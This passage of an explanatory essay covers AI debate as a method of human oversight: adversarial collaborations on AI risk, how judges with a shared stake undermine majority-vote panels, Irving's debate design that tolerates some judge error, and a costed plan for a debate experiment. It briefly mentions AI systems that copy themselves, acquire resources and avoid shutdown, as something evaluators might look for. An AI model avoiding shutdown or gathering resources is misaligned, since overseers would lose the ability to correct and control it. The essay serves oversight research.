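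Putting £500 in escrow also gives a scientist one more reason to want a particular result, so neither bettor should judge the debates or label the transcripts. The arbiter should earn the same fee whoever wins the bet.

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together. Each side can object to a test that favors the other, and they agree on what each possible result would mean before they see any. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, tried a version of this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The typical worrier put the chance at 20 percent and the typical skeptic at 0.12 percent.

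The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One was whether outside evaluators would find AI systems that could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Neither side changed its views much during the project. The participants' own forecasts implied that the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the 20-point gap between the two sides by about 1 percentage point.

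That result is disappointing for anyone who hoped to settle the argument, but it is useful. Without that result, each side might have expected the next few years to prove it right, and then accused the other of ignoring the evidence.

Naming in advance what would change your mind also makes your beliefs easier to check. Suppose a skeptic gives catastrophe a 1 percent chance and says that the evaluators' discovery would raise this to 10 percent. The skeptic thinks there is a 5 percent chance of the discovery. If x is the skeptic's forecast when the evaluators find nothing, then

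0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × x = 1,

so x is about 0.5 percent. A skeptic who says that finding nothing would make no difference has contradicted themselves. And if the evaluators do make the discovery and the skeptic moves only to 2 percent, everyone can see the difference from what they promised.

But nobody can force the skeptic to move to 10. The skeptic still resolves the question about their own belief, and may have learned something else in the meantime. If they don't move, the commitment only requires them to explain why.

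### Three judges with the same stake

Researchers can also commit to a panel of judges that decides by majority vote. Suppose three judges are each right 70 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3 percent. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1 percent. The majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time.

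This gain depends on the mistakes being unrelated, and a shared stake relates them. Suppose the true answer suits all three judges on half of the questions and displeases them on the other half. In every row of this table, a single judge is right 70 percent of the time overall:

| Each judge is right when the truth suits them | Each judge is right when it doesn't | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
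| 70% | 70% | 78.4% |
| 90% | 50% | 73.6% |
| 96% | 44% | 70.3% |
| 100% | 40% | 67.6% |

In the third row, the panel is hardly better than one judge. In the last row it is worse, because when each judge is usually wrong about an unwelcome truth, the majority is wrong even more often. Adding judges makes this worse, and a very large panel of the same kind would be right on every welcome question and wrong on every unwelcome one, for an overall accuracy of 50 percent. Shared false beliefs did similar damage to Carro and colleagues' panels.

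Mixing stakes works much better. Suppose a panel has one judge from the second row, one with the opposite stake, and one with no stake who is right 70 percent of the time. On any question, one of the two judges with stakes has a 90 percent chance of being right and the other has a 50 percent chance, so the majority is right 80 percent of the time. A researcher who can't find neutral judges can therefore look for judges with opposing stakes, provided the stakes are about equally strong.

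The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for AI safety research, lists among its open problems how to pool human raters and weight them by confidence. Confidence weighting could backfire when judges share a stake in the outcome, because those who badly want an answer to be true may also feel surest about it.

### Planning for judges who are wrong

If every available judge has the same stake, no panel will fix the problem. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, argued in a 2025 post for UK AISI that oversight should be able to tolerate some systematic human error. He starts by assuming that judges are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

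In his version of debate, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may replace the judge's answers with whatever he likes on any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of typical questions. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only when her argument would survive any errors of that size. If ε is 1 percent, Bob can overrule the judge on 10 of every 1,000 typical questions. If Alice's whole case depends on one answer, Bob overrules it and she loses, even if she is right. She needs enough separate support that he can't overrule all of it.

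A full list of the questions on which Bob wants to overrule the judge would be too long to write down, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob before the debate starts and asking it, fresh each time, whether to overrule the judge on a given question. Testing the copy on a sample of typical questions shows whether it overrules the judge too often. This is another form of pre-commitment, because Bob has to settle his objections to the judge before he sees how the debate goes.

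It is hard to decide what counts as a typical question, because debaters influence which questions reach the judge. Suppose 1 percent of the questions people normally answer are about vaccines, and a judge with a strong conviction about vaccines gets all of those wrong and everything else right. This judge meets the assumption, but might get nearly every answer wrong in a debate about vaccines. A stake produces this kind of error, concentrated on the subjects where the judge has something to lose.

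A reader of the post raised the opposite problem. Any one claim may depend on a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob could overrule every answer that matters and Alice could lose cases she should win. The same reader asked how to measure ε without correct answers for comparison. One option is to have larger teams of experts spend longer on a sample of questions. Another is to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little, so that the safety margin depends on how much loss of usefulness users can tolerate.

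Debate experiments could at least provide evidence about which questions judges get wrong. A small ε may be realistic if only 10 percent of their mistakes are on questions they care about, but if 90 percent are, researchers should treat those questions separately.

### A debate study with hired judges

Suppose a team wants to know whether debate beats consultancy when hired judges read finished transcripts written by AI experts. The team prepares one debate and one consultancy on each of 116 questions, with the consultant arguing for the correct answer half the time. Three judges read each of the 232 transcripts, and each judge reads only one, so the team needs 696 judges.

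The number of verdicts needed depends on the size of the lead the team wants to detect. If debate's true accuracy is 88 percent and consultancy's is 78, about 217 independent verdicts per method give an 80 percent chance of a significant result. Judges who read the same transcript tend to make the same mistakes, and if their verdicts have a correlation of 0.3, the team needs 60 percent more, or 348 per method.

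1. After its pilots, the team registers the main comparison, the number of judges and the exact reading time below which it will exclude someone. A researcher who doubts that debate works helps write the plan, and both sides state what they would conclude from a lead of 0, 5 or 10 points. This limits the team's allegiance to debate. It may take weeks of arguing, and any surprise outside the plan will need another study to confirm it.

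2. An outside arbiter on a fixed fee removes questions with arguable answers before the AI experts write anything, then keeps the answer key and scores the verdicts. Researchers who hope debate will win can't drop the questions it lost. The team pays the fee and gives up some of its most interesting questions, since those are often the arguable ones.

3. The software assigns each judge one transcript at random and doesn't mention the other method. Judges then have little chance to develop a loyalty to debate or to try harder for it. The price is hundreds of judges instead of the 21 in the main test by Khan and colleagues, and the results will describe beginners.

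4. Before reading, judges rank the kinds of evidence that should settle the question. This makes it harder for someone protecting a conviction to change standards halfway through. It takes a few minutes, and some judges may undervalue a good argument of a kind they didn't expect.

5. A random half of the judges also enter a starting probability. Comparing the two halves shows whether pride in a first answer holds people back. The team loses the baseline for the other half, and would probably miss an effect on accuracy smaller than about 8 points.

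6. Each judge earns £6 for half an hour, plus a bonus that averages £2 under a proper scoring rule. The bonus works against small stakes, such as wanting to seem hard to fool, but probably won't outweigh a strong conviction. The total comes to about £5,600 before the recruitment website's fees.

7. After giving a verdict, judges say which answer they had hoped was true and how much they would have minded the other one. The three judges of each transcript also count as a panel, so the team can compare panels that shared a hope with panels that were divided. This looks for stakes that a majority vote can't remove. Asking at the end keeps the question from influencing the verdict, but some judges will adjust their remembered hopes to match the answer they just gave.
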